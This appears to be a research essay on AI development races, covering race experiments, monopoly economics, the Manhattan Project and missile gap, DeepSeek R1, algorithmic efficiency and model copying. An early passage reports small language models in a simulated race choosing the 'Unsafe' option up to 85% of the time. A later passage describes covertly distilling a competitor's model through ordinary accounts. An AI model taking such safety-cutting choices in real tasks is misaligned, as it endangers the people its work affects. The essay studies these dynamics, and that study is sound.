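A player who is certain to win a nine-round race gains 1.4 points from one more Unsafe choice. When the maximum risk is 90%, that choice also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 points, an expected loss of 11. When the maximum risk is 10%, the expected loss is only about 1.2 points, so even a player with no rival to fear has a slight reason to start choosing Unsafe.

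#### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models. In races among three to five copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, leaders chose Unsafe 20% of the time, players in the middle 30%, and those in last place 33%. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time, players in the middle 54%, and those in last place 50%. Another small model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

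Pham and colleagues do not conclude that leading made GPT-5-nano reckless, because Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, and players who choose them often are more likely to be in front. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Since the least careful player tends to take the lead in a race that rewards speed, that player's later behaviour is poor evidence of how leading would affect a careful player.

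The models may also have understood the game poorly. In a test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changes the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions about risk had a much larger effect than position in the race. Across the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence of how companies or their managers would behave.

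### Why a monopolist might innovate slowly or quickly

Unlike players in a laboratory experiment, companies already have a business to protect. Economists have identified two ways this affects a dominant firm.

Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist that improves its product replaces profits it was already earning, so it gains only the difference. If it earns 100 a year and would earn 130 with a better product, the improvement is worth 30 a year to it. An outsider that used the same invention to enter the market might earn 60, all of it new income. The same reluctance to replace its own profits also slows the established firm in Reinganum's model.

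Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the opposite motive in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose the outsider will get the invention if the monopolist does not, and competition would then cut the monopolist's profit to 40 a year. The monopolist is choosing between 130 and 40, so the invention is worth 90 a year to it and 60 to the outsider. In general, the monopolist will outbid the outsider whenever one firm alone would earn more than the two competing firms would earn combined.

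In this example, the threat of entry triples what the invention is worth to the monopolist. The monopolist acts on what it believes, so the entrant does not have to be real. A dominant AI developer would have only Arrow's smaller reward for building its next model unless it perceived a challenger, in which case it would also want to keep that challenger out.

Gilbert and Newbery noted that a firm may patent an invention to block others and then leave it unused. An AI developer could likewise finish a model quickly and not release it, which would not count as pacing.

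Arrow's motive would restrain an AI leader more if its current profits were large relative to what its next system could earn. If that system could do most office work, the profits from today's chatbots would be small in comparison, and protecting them would be little reason to wait.

### Processors and hard disks

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses a statistical model of the market for personal-computer processors to calculate what Intel would have done without AMD, its only serious rival. Intel was usually ahead of AMD. In the model, processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, but customers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year because Intel would have charged more.

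Intel would have kept innovating without a rival because processors last for years. People who own a good one buy another only if it is clearly better, so Intel has to compete with the chips it has already sold. A monopolist can also charge more for each improvement than a firm with a rival can, so each improvement is more profitable.

This directly supports residual pressure, though the number comes from a simulated market, not from a real period without AMD. The mechanism also fits AI imperfectly. Most customers pay to use a model on the developer's computers and do not own a copy, so a developer without rivals could keep collecting fees for an old model, or withdraw it. It would need a better model mainly to win new customers or sell more to existing ones.

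In the hard-disk industry, Arrow's motive was stronger. Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) examines why established manufacturers were slower than new firms to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. The established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt the newcomers and could make the change more cheaply. Even so, in his estimates for 1981 to 1998, their reluctance to compete with their own older drives explains at least 57% of the difference.

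The findings about incumbents in the two industries are opposite, which fits a wider pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han note that economists have found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Removing a leader's rivals could therefore speed the leader up or slow it down, depending on how strong the competition was before.

### How far this carries over to AI

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Those in Kassab and Xie's study earned about 29 Canadian dollars on average, and the worst outcome in the AI race was losing the earnings from one game. People might be far more careful with a technology that could kill them. Still, players did not respond when the maximum risk of losing those earnings rose from 60% to 90%, which is discouraging because the argument for a single leader depends on the leader noticing danger and acting on it.

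Leaders in the laboratory races also have an easier position than a leading AI developer, because they can see the score, while the developer has to guess at its rivals' unreleased models. Leaders who could see that they were two points ahead still chose high effort 73% of the time, so uncertainty is unlikely to make a real leader more relaxed.

Intel and the disk makers knew their markets and had far more money at risk, but no processor or disk drive threatened to destroy the industry, so their behaviour shows how commercial motives work when speed is not dangerous. An AI leader would have a reason to slow down that Intel never had, but only if it took the danger seriously. Otherwise it would have the same motives as Intel, which Goettler and Gordon estimate would have been enough to keep Intel innovating without a rival.

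## Misjudging how close the rivals are

A leader sets its pace by the lead it thinks it has. If its nearest rival is a year behind but it believes the gap is two months, it will move as fast as a developer whose lead really is two months.

Leaders may tend to overestimate their rivals, for two reasons. A leader knows its own failures in detail, such as failed training runs and features that still don't work, but it mostly sees its rivals' finished products and announcements, which make them look more competent than they are. Underestimating a rival also seems riskier than overestimating one. A leader that underestimates a rival may lose its position, and whoever made the estimate will get the blame, whereas overestimating a rival makes the leader hurry unnecessarily, which it may never discover.

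Secrecy makes it harder for a leader to judge how close its rivals are, because a quiet rival may have nothing to show or may be hiding something good. Even if this doesn't bias the leader's estimate, it makes the estimate less certain, which can be enough to make the leader hurry.

Suppose a leader's best guess is that its nearest rival is 12 months behind, and that the errors in such guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 months. There is then a 7% chance that the rival is less than 3 months behind or already ahead. If the standard deviation is 10 months, the chance rises to 18%. The leader's best guess would then have to be 18 months for the chance to fall back to 7%.

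Whether an 18% chance of being caught justifies hurrying depends on the stakes. If hurrying protects the leader completely, it is worthwhile when being caught would be more than about five times as bad as hurrying. At a 7% chance, being caught would have to be about 15 times as bad. A leader that sees defeat as intolerable will hurry at almost any probability above zero.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Scientists in Nazi Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and several European physicists who had moved to America were extremely worried about what would follow, according to the Nuclear Museum. HistoryNet reports that the Germans had also started uranium research two years before the Americans and quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after an Allied attack. They were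 stockpiling heavy water, and the only use anyone could think of for it was a uranium chain reaction, according to The New York Review of Books.

All of this was true, but it was consistent with a programme to build a reactor as well as one to build a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. The warning helped his case for speeding up the American work.

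By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never expanded it into an industrial programme. They also misjudged their rivals, thinking it very unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed.

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. He had already set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what the Germans had done.

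In November 1944 the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, where several leading German scientists held university posts. The scientists wouldn't talk, but the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found their papers. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

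The Manhattan Project did not slow down. One scientist at its Los Alamos laboratory, Joseph Rotblat, left once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He wrote that he left because "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". For the others, the project now had another purpose, to use the bomb against Japan.

Fear of Germany also affected safety. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, attribute the decision not to delay partly to uncertainty about German progress. But the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the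 project was still hurrying by then.

Few historical cases come closer to testing what a leader does once its rival is gone. The United States continued its project, which shows that a project can outlast the rival that prompted it. But the country was still at war, and a leader at peace might have stopped.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and by 1958 American intelligence predicted thousands in the 1960s. Americans called this supposed Soviet lead the missile gap.

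Khrushchev was bluffing. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They think Khrushchev hoped the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind. The Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States built faster instead.

The United States had made the same mistake a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957 it estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and it built up a fleet of more than 2,500 of its own. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 heavy bombers.

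The United States hurried to build missiles until 1961 because it believed there was a missile gap. It kept building after learning that it had been ahead by ten to one, even though the corrected estimate removed one argument for the build-up. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, most of them built after the correction.

### Szilárd and Ellsberg

Some of the people who pushed hardest in these races hated the weapons they were helping to build. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging the United States to work on a bomb, because they feared Hitler would get one first. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned the government not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. Einstein later said he would have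 done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Daniel Ellsberg, who had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, joined RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, in the late 1950s. He worked 70-hour weeks there on how to deter a Soviet missile attack. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. He wrote long afterwards that "this apprehension was based on illusion". The 1961 figures also changed his view of what the Soviet leaders wanted, since a government intent on a surprise attack would have built far more than four missiles while it had the chance.

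Both men thought they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian state, but in neither case was the other state racing. People who worry about AI could make the same mistake. If they came to believe that a reckless opponent was about to build a very powerful system, they might support a crash programme to build one first. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP, and an AI programme on that scale would make the danger arrive sooner, with no benefit if the opponent was not racing. The obvious precaution is to find out whether there is a race before joining it, and to be wary when the evidence for one is too secret for outsiders to check.

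Leaders can underestimate rivals as well as overestimate them, and the two cases do not show that feared rivals are usually imaginary. In 1942 the American and German programmes were still in similar positions, so the early fear of Germany was reasonable. At the end of 1943 British intelligence assessed the German programme correctly, but Groves thought it too risky to act on that assessment. The United States made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, which it expected to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in 1949. The Americans also underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik, and President Eisenhower gave speed in their own satellite programme a low priority.

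### Would better information calm a leader?

Formal models suggest that better intelligence about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even if it corrects misjudgments that would make leaders hurry. Armstrong and colleagues compare three versions of their race, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. In the first column, losing is as bad as a disaster and capabilities vary widely. In the second, losing is half as bad as a disaster and capabilities vary little, so cutting corners matters more than skill.

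| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but companies that test their own products can't realistically stay ignorant, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Learning the rival's capability raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second.

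Learning a rival's capability leads a leader to choose more safety if it is far ahead and less if its lead is small, a difference that the averages hide. In the first column, for example, a leader with a capability of 1.6 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.8, where 1 is complete safety. If it then learns that its rival is at 0.4, it raises its safety level to 1. If it learns instead that its rival is at 1.4, it cuts its safety level to 0.2.

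Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, through a number m that they call decisiveness. If a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

exp(m × performance 1) / (exp(m × performance 1) + exp(m × performance 2)).

The parameter m sets how much performance matters relative to luck. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. In one example with high enmity, letting the states see each other's capabilities increases the danger when m is above about 6 and reduces it when m is below that. At m = 6, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95%. When m is lower, cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to justify the danger, even in a close race.

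Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in history. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union and the United States were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up. South Africa built its bombs in secret, and no rival raced against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

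If the models are right, better information would affect the race between American AI companies differently from the race between the United States and China. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so learning exactly where their rivals stand might frighten them. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, and the US government might relax if it were sure of this, unless it thought China could overtake it with a single advance.

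These models concern what a leader knows when it chooses how much risk to take. A leader that has already slowed down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. In the main version of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. They also consider a version in which a new AI model stays hidden for a fixed time and brings profit and danger only when the firm deploys it. In that version, a firm can promise to pace, secretly go at full speed, and build a lead before its rival can respond.

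Joint pacing can survive a longer delay when the hazard is higher. Suppose two level firms have the profit figures from Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example and face a constant hazard whenever capabilities are above the safety threshold. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, joint pacing is possible at a hazard of 0.9 only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09, because the firms have less to fear from a race and so more reason to cheat. Above the upper cut-off of 1.0, joint pacing survives any delay, and below the lower cut-off of 0.5, it fails with even the shortest delay.

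Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. One way would be to let outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company and track its research. The proposal would help only with rivals that accept it, and a Chinese company would have little reason to trust evaluators that its American competitors had chosen.

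*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which a firm can stop for good but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster is certain, which cannot happen in the model when they see each other stop immediately. But faster detection does not always help. If each firm is only moderately confident that the other would ever stop, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, and stopping early is then no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

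### Whether China is in the same race

The Trump administration opens its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims differ from their users' aims. Both statements assume that an opponent is pursuing the same goal.

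The evidence for that assumption includes Chinese companies' stated plans. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a unilateral ban on superintelligence by citing Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. He had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chinese developers have also followed American advances quickly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model.

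In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. Each advance is soon copied, so the country in front gains only a temporary advantage. A leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, who learn from what it releases. On their reading, DeepSeek's four-month lag behind o1 shows that knowledge spreads, and o1 helped DeepSeek just by proving that the approach worked. They add that talk of a race can produce one, since each side takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that uncertainty leads one side to take precautions that the other sees as aggression.

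The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wu's roadmap is evidence of what one company wants, but it is weak evidence of whether the Chinese government has a crash programme. A chief executive with investors to impress also has a reason to sound ambitious, as Khrushchev did. Arbel and Tokson argue that coming first would not bring lasting dominance, but they do not show that China's leaders agree. A country can race for lasting dominance even if winning would not bring it.

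Arbel and Tokson doubt that an AI system that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. They expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, and they think the eventual limits will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have an advantage. If they are wrong and a short lead could become permanent, Washington has a reason to worry about a close follower even if Beijing has not yet decided to race.

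The size of Beijing's effort may be easier to judge than its intentions, which this evidence does not settle. As the Manhattan Project grew, Americans could see how much industry a bomb required and that Germany was unlikely to be able to mount such an effort or hide it. American officials could similarly estimate how many chips and how much electricity a Chinese crash programme would need, and look for them. That check would miss a rival that had found a method requiring far less of both.

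## Fear of being overtaken by a new method

A leader can watch a follower catch up using the same methods, but a follower with a new method may overtake it without warning. A leader that fears this may think no lead is long enough.

### Why a long lead can provoke a gamble

*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two firms competing to make the better product. Each can use a standard method or one that Andrews calls "crazy", which is less likely to succeed for the same effort. The standard method costs more the further a follower falls behind, because the follower must first acquire more of the leader's knowledge and skills. The crazy method uses little of that knowledge, so its cost does not depend on how far behind the follower is. One success with either method puts the follower a step ahead of the leader.

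A follower that is far enough behind gives up if only the standard method exists. If the crazy method exists too, the follower switches to it once the gap reaches a certain size, and then works equally hard however much further it falls behind. In one of Andrews's simulations, a unit of effort on the standard method costs the follower 11 at a gap of one step, 13 at two steps and 59 at ten. The crazy method costs 10.25 at any gap but is only 83% as likely to succeed, which is equivalent to a cost of about 12.3. The follower therefore switches at a gap of two, where the standard method costs more than that.

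Andrews took the idea from physics. In the mid-1980s most researchers expected organic compounds to yield the next high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, Bednorz and Müller, instead tried a class of minerals called perovskites and far exceeded the previous temperature record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, so they would have needed years of study to take the conventional route.

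The model explains why a long lead can provoke the gamble that the leader fears. It doesn't show that the gamble is likely to work, because Andrews assumes that one success is enough to overtake the leader, however long its lead.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 caused the best-known scare of this kind. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

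*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training. DeepSeek started with V3, a language model it had released in December 2024, and gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The program rewarded correct answers in the right format, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. This stage needed neither human-written examples of good reasoning nor the second large model that the usual algorithm trains to estimate how well an answer will score.

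This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to make R1, which scored 79.8%. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

The figure of about $5.6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, leaving out earlier research and trial runs. In September 2025 it disclosed that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Together, the two figures come to about $5.9 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model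 cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

Even so, DeepSeek's training was efficient. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare V3's chip hours with the 30.84 million Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 11 times as many. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

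CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* recalls that investors around the world sold technology shares, fearing for the dominance of companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. According to NDTV, the fall briefly took hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of big American technology companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and said that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December and was already planning a January launch. Altman's remark shows that a leader felt pressure from a challenger, but not that OpenAI developed new capabilities any faster, since a company can bring a launch forward without speeding up development.

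DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests, using a similar method at lower cost, but it did not pass OpenAI. The gap between China and the US did not close afterwards either. In July 2026, NDTV reported a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By December 2026, most estimates of the lag for Chinese models in general were still around six or seven months.

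### How fast the cost of a capability falls

R1's low cost was less surprising than it seemed, because better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed for any given capability every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, puts the yearly reduction at a factor of 3 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at only 2 to 6.

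Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the main estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include two from a paper he co-wrote, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and one from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Range |
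|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages, such as training in reasoning. It measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the minimum cost of a model that matches an existing capability falls. That is the right measure for a follower, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone can reach a new capability.

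The estimate also depends on the method. MIRI fitted a line for each level of capability to estimate how fast the computing power needed to reach it falls. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, while a weighted average of the lines gives 60-fold. Few companies publish how much computing power they used, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing power. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

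Ho thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, some of it written by larger models. Researchers usually count only the computing power used to train the smaller model, which makes the reduction in computing power look bigger. Developers also tune newer models to the tests, which exaggerates progress further.

There is also evidence that some efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In small experiments, the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 6 to 26 times as computing power increased thirtyfold. The paper extrapolates a combined advantage of more than 20,000 times for the modern design at the scale of real models, but its experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that scale. If the extrapolation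 is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas comes from using a few ideas on a larger scale.

The rate determines how long a leader's expensive result stays expensive. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's computing power and learns of every improvement at once. If both budgets grow by a factor of g a year and efficiency improves by a factor of k, the follower trails by

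ln 10 / ln(g × k)

years. The last column below uses g = 5, the recent growth rate for the largest training runs according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computing power needed halves every | A tenth is enough after | Follower trails by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
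| 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 months | 5 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag but never puts the follower ahead, because the leader benefits from the same improvements. To catch up, the follower would need to make a tenfold gain and keep it from the leader. Ho's best guess is that a gain that large takes the whole industry a year.

A single discovery may be enough to offset a leader's advantage in computing power. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. If a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power had found the method first and kept it secret, it might have matched OpenAI on those tests.

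### Bets on other paradigms

Some well-funded companies hope to build AI by an entirely different method. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change instead of which word comes next. In November 2025, World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, released Marble, a model that generates three-dimensional environments from text and pictures.

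At the end of November 2026, none of the three companies had a model near the top of the general rankings. This is weak evidence against world models, because the rankings mostly test language, coding and office work. It is even weaker evidence against Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing and so could have achieved nothing or be close to a breakthrough.

### Why the leader may benefit most from a new method

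In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asks whether developers with little computing power can make up for it by being clever. He grants that scarcity gives them a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing power. Developers at the frontier may prefer proven methods, because a failed training run costs them far more. This resembles the mechanism in Andrews's model, although Ho doubts that it favours followers overall.

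One reason is that finding new methods also takes computing power. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, partly because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Josephson, a co-author of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Rich companies can also offer higher salaries. Ho puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model both came from Google or OpenAI.

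A leader can also copy a challenger's method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, and a computer scientist who reviewed the paper told Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". A leader with ten times the inventor's computing power can apply a published method on a larger scale, and gains more than the inventor if the saving grows with scale. ChinaTalk puts the best American laboratories' advantage in computing power at about 16 times and agrees that Chinese efficiency gains spread to American companies.

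Ho concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, but he accepts that they might if there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning models. His argument is strongest when inventors publish their methods. A company that expected to overtake the leader would have good reason to keep its method secret, and the leader would then have to work it out from the finished product. Even after the leader had the method, a new training run might take three months.

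### Whether speed protects a leader

Speed does help a leader against a follower using the same method. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. He may have been wrong about how much harm a slower pace would do, but a leader that slows down loses some of its lead to a follower that keeps going.

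The argument is much weaker against a rival using a different method. Suppose that method has a 1% chance of succeeding in any month, however fast the leader moves. Its chance of succeeding within two years is then 21%. If any success overtakes the leader, as in Andrews's model, the leader can't reduce that risk by moving faster.

A longer lead does help if the new method brings only a limited jump. A jump worth ten months of progress would carry a follower past a leader seven months ahead, but not past one twelve months ahead. A leader moving 25% faster than its follower would need 20 months to extend its lead from seven months to twelve, and would run the added risks of haste throughout. The follower would also learn from the leader's faster progress, so the gain would probably be smaller.

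Extending the lead may also push the follower to try the crazy method, since the follower in Andrews's model gives up on the standard method when the gap becomes too wide. The leader doesn't speed up in response, because a wider gap no longer discourages a follower that has switched. The leader's only remaining reason for effort is the higher profit from a better product. In Andrews's simulations, the leader puts less effort into building a big lead when the crazy method is made slightly cheaper.

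Researching several methods protects a leader more directly. A leader with ten times a follower's computing power could match all of the follower's computing power by using a tenth of its own on alternatives. If the leader's computing power grows fivefold a year, this would delay its main programme by only about three and a half weeks. The leader might find the new method first, and if another developer did, it would at least have people who could recognise and copy the method.

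Research into alternative methods may still fail to protect a leader. Google researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, yet OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT and took the lead, so a leader must also be willing to act on what its researchers find. Successful research into alternatives also adds to capabilities. A leader that wanted to pace itself could study other methods on a small scale and keep computing power in reserve, so that it could quickly adopt one if a rival made it work.

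### When the fear justifies haste

A leader has more reason to hurry if the first developer to reach some point gains an advantage that no later method can undo. The most likely such point is AI that can do AI research by itself. A leader that built such AI first could use it to search for alternative methods faster than any rival, so progress with the current method would also protect the leader against new ones.

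Whether such a point exists depends partly on how much efficiency improves with more research. In the standard model, progress feeds on itself if doubling all the research done so far would more than double efficiency. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. He leans against runaway progress, because large efficiency gains may require larger training runs as well as more research. But he sees about a 15% chance that efficiency would rise 100,000-fold within a year once AI has automated AI research.

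Suppose the leader is two years from a secure position and could get there in 18 months by hurrying. With the same 1% monthly chance of a rival breakthrough, hurrying reduces the chance of being overtaken before then by 4.9 percentage points, from 21.4% to 16.5%. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as being overtaken, hurrying is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. That may be hard, because the leader would be hurrying just as its AI systems were becoming able to improve themselves, when mistakes could do the most harm.

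If no position is secure, the leader remains vulnerable to a new method no matter how much it hurries. A leader that hurries because it wrongly believes it is close to a secure position takes on extra risk and can still lose its lead to the next discovery.

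## Theft, distillation and copying

A follower without a better method of its own can still copy the leader's. It pays only for the copying, not for the experiments that failed before the leader reached the capability, so even a rival with weak research can stay close behind.

Copying alone won't put a follower ahead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Still, if a follower can close most of the gap cheaply, a leader that wanted to use its lead for safety work has less time to do it.

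### What a follower can take

ChinaTalk calls everything that a follower gains from the leader's work "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind someone else. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A thief who has them needs only chips to run the model. Stolen methods are worth less, because the thief still has to do the training.

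Much of what followers learn from a leader, they learn legally. Engineers change employers and take what they know with them, and companies publish papers. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which other researchers nearly reproduced within seven months. Followers can also learn from a product what is worth building. *The Imitation Trap*, published by AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

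Followers can also wait for training data to get cheaper. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning tasks, which a model practices on and learns from by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same material to more buyers a few months later, at a far lower price.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model, which they can do with only accounts and a lot of questions, without breaking in. The copier can target particular skills by choosing what to ask, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. How much it gains depends partly on how many answers it collects and how much computing power it has, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*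 (2026).

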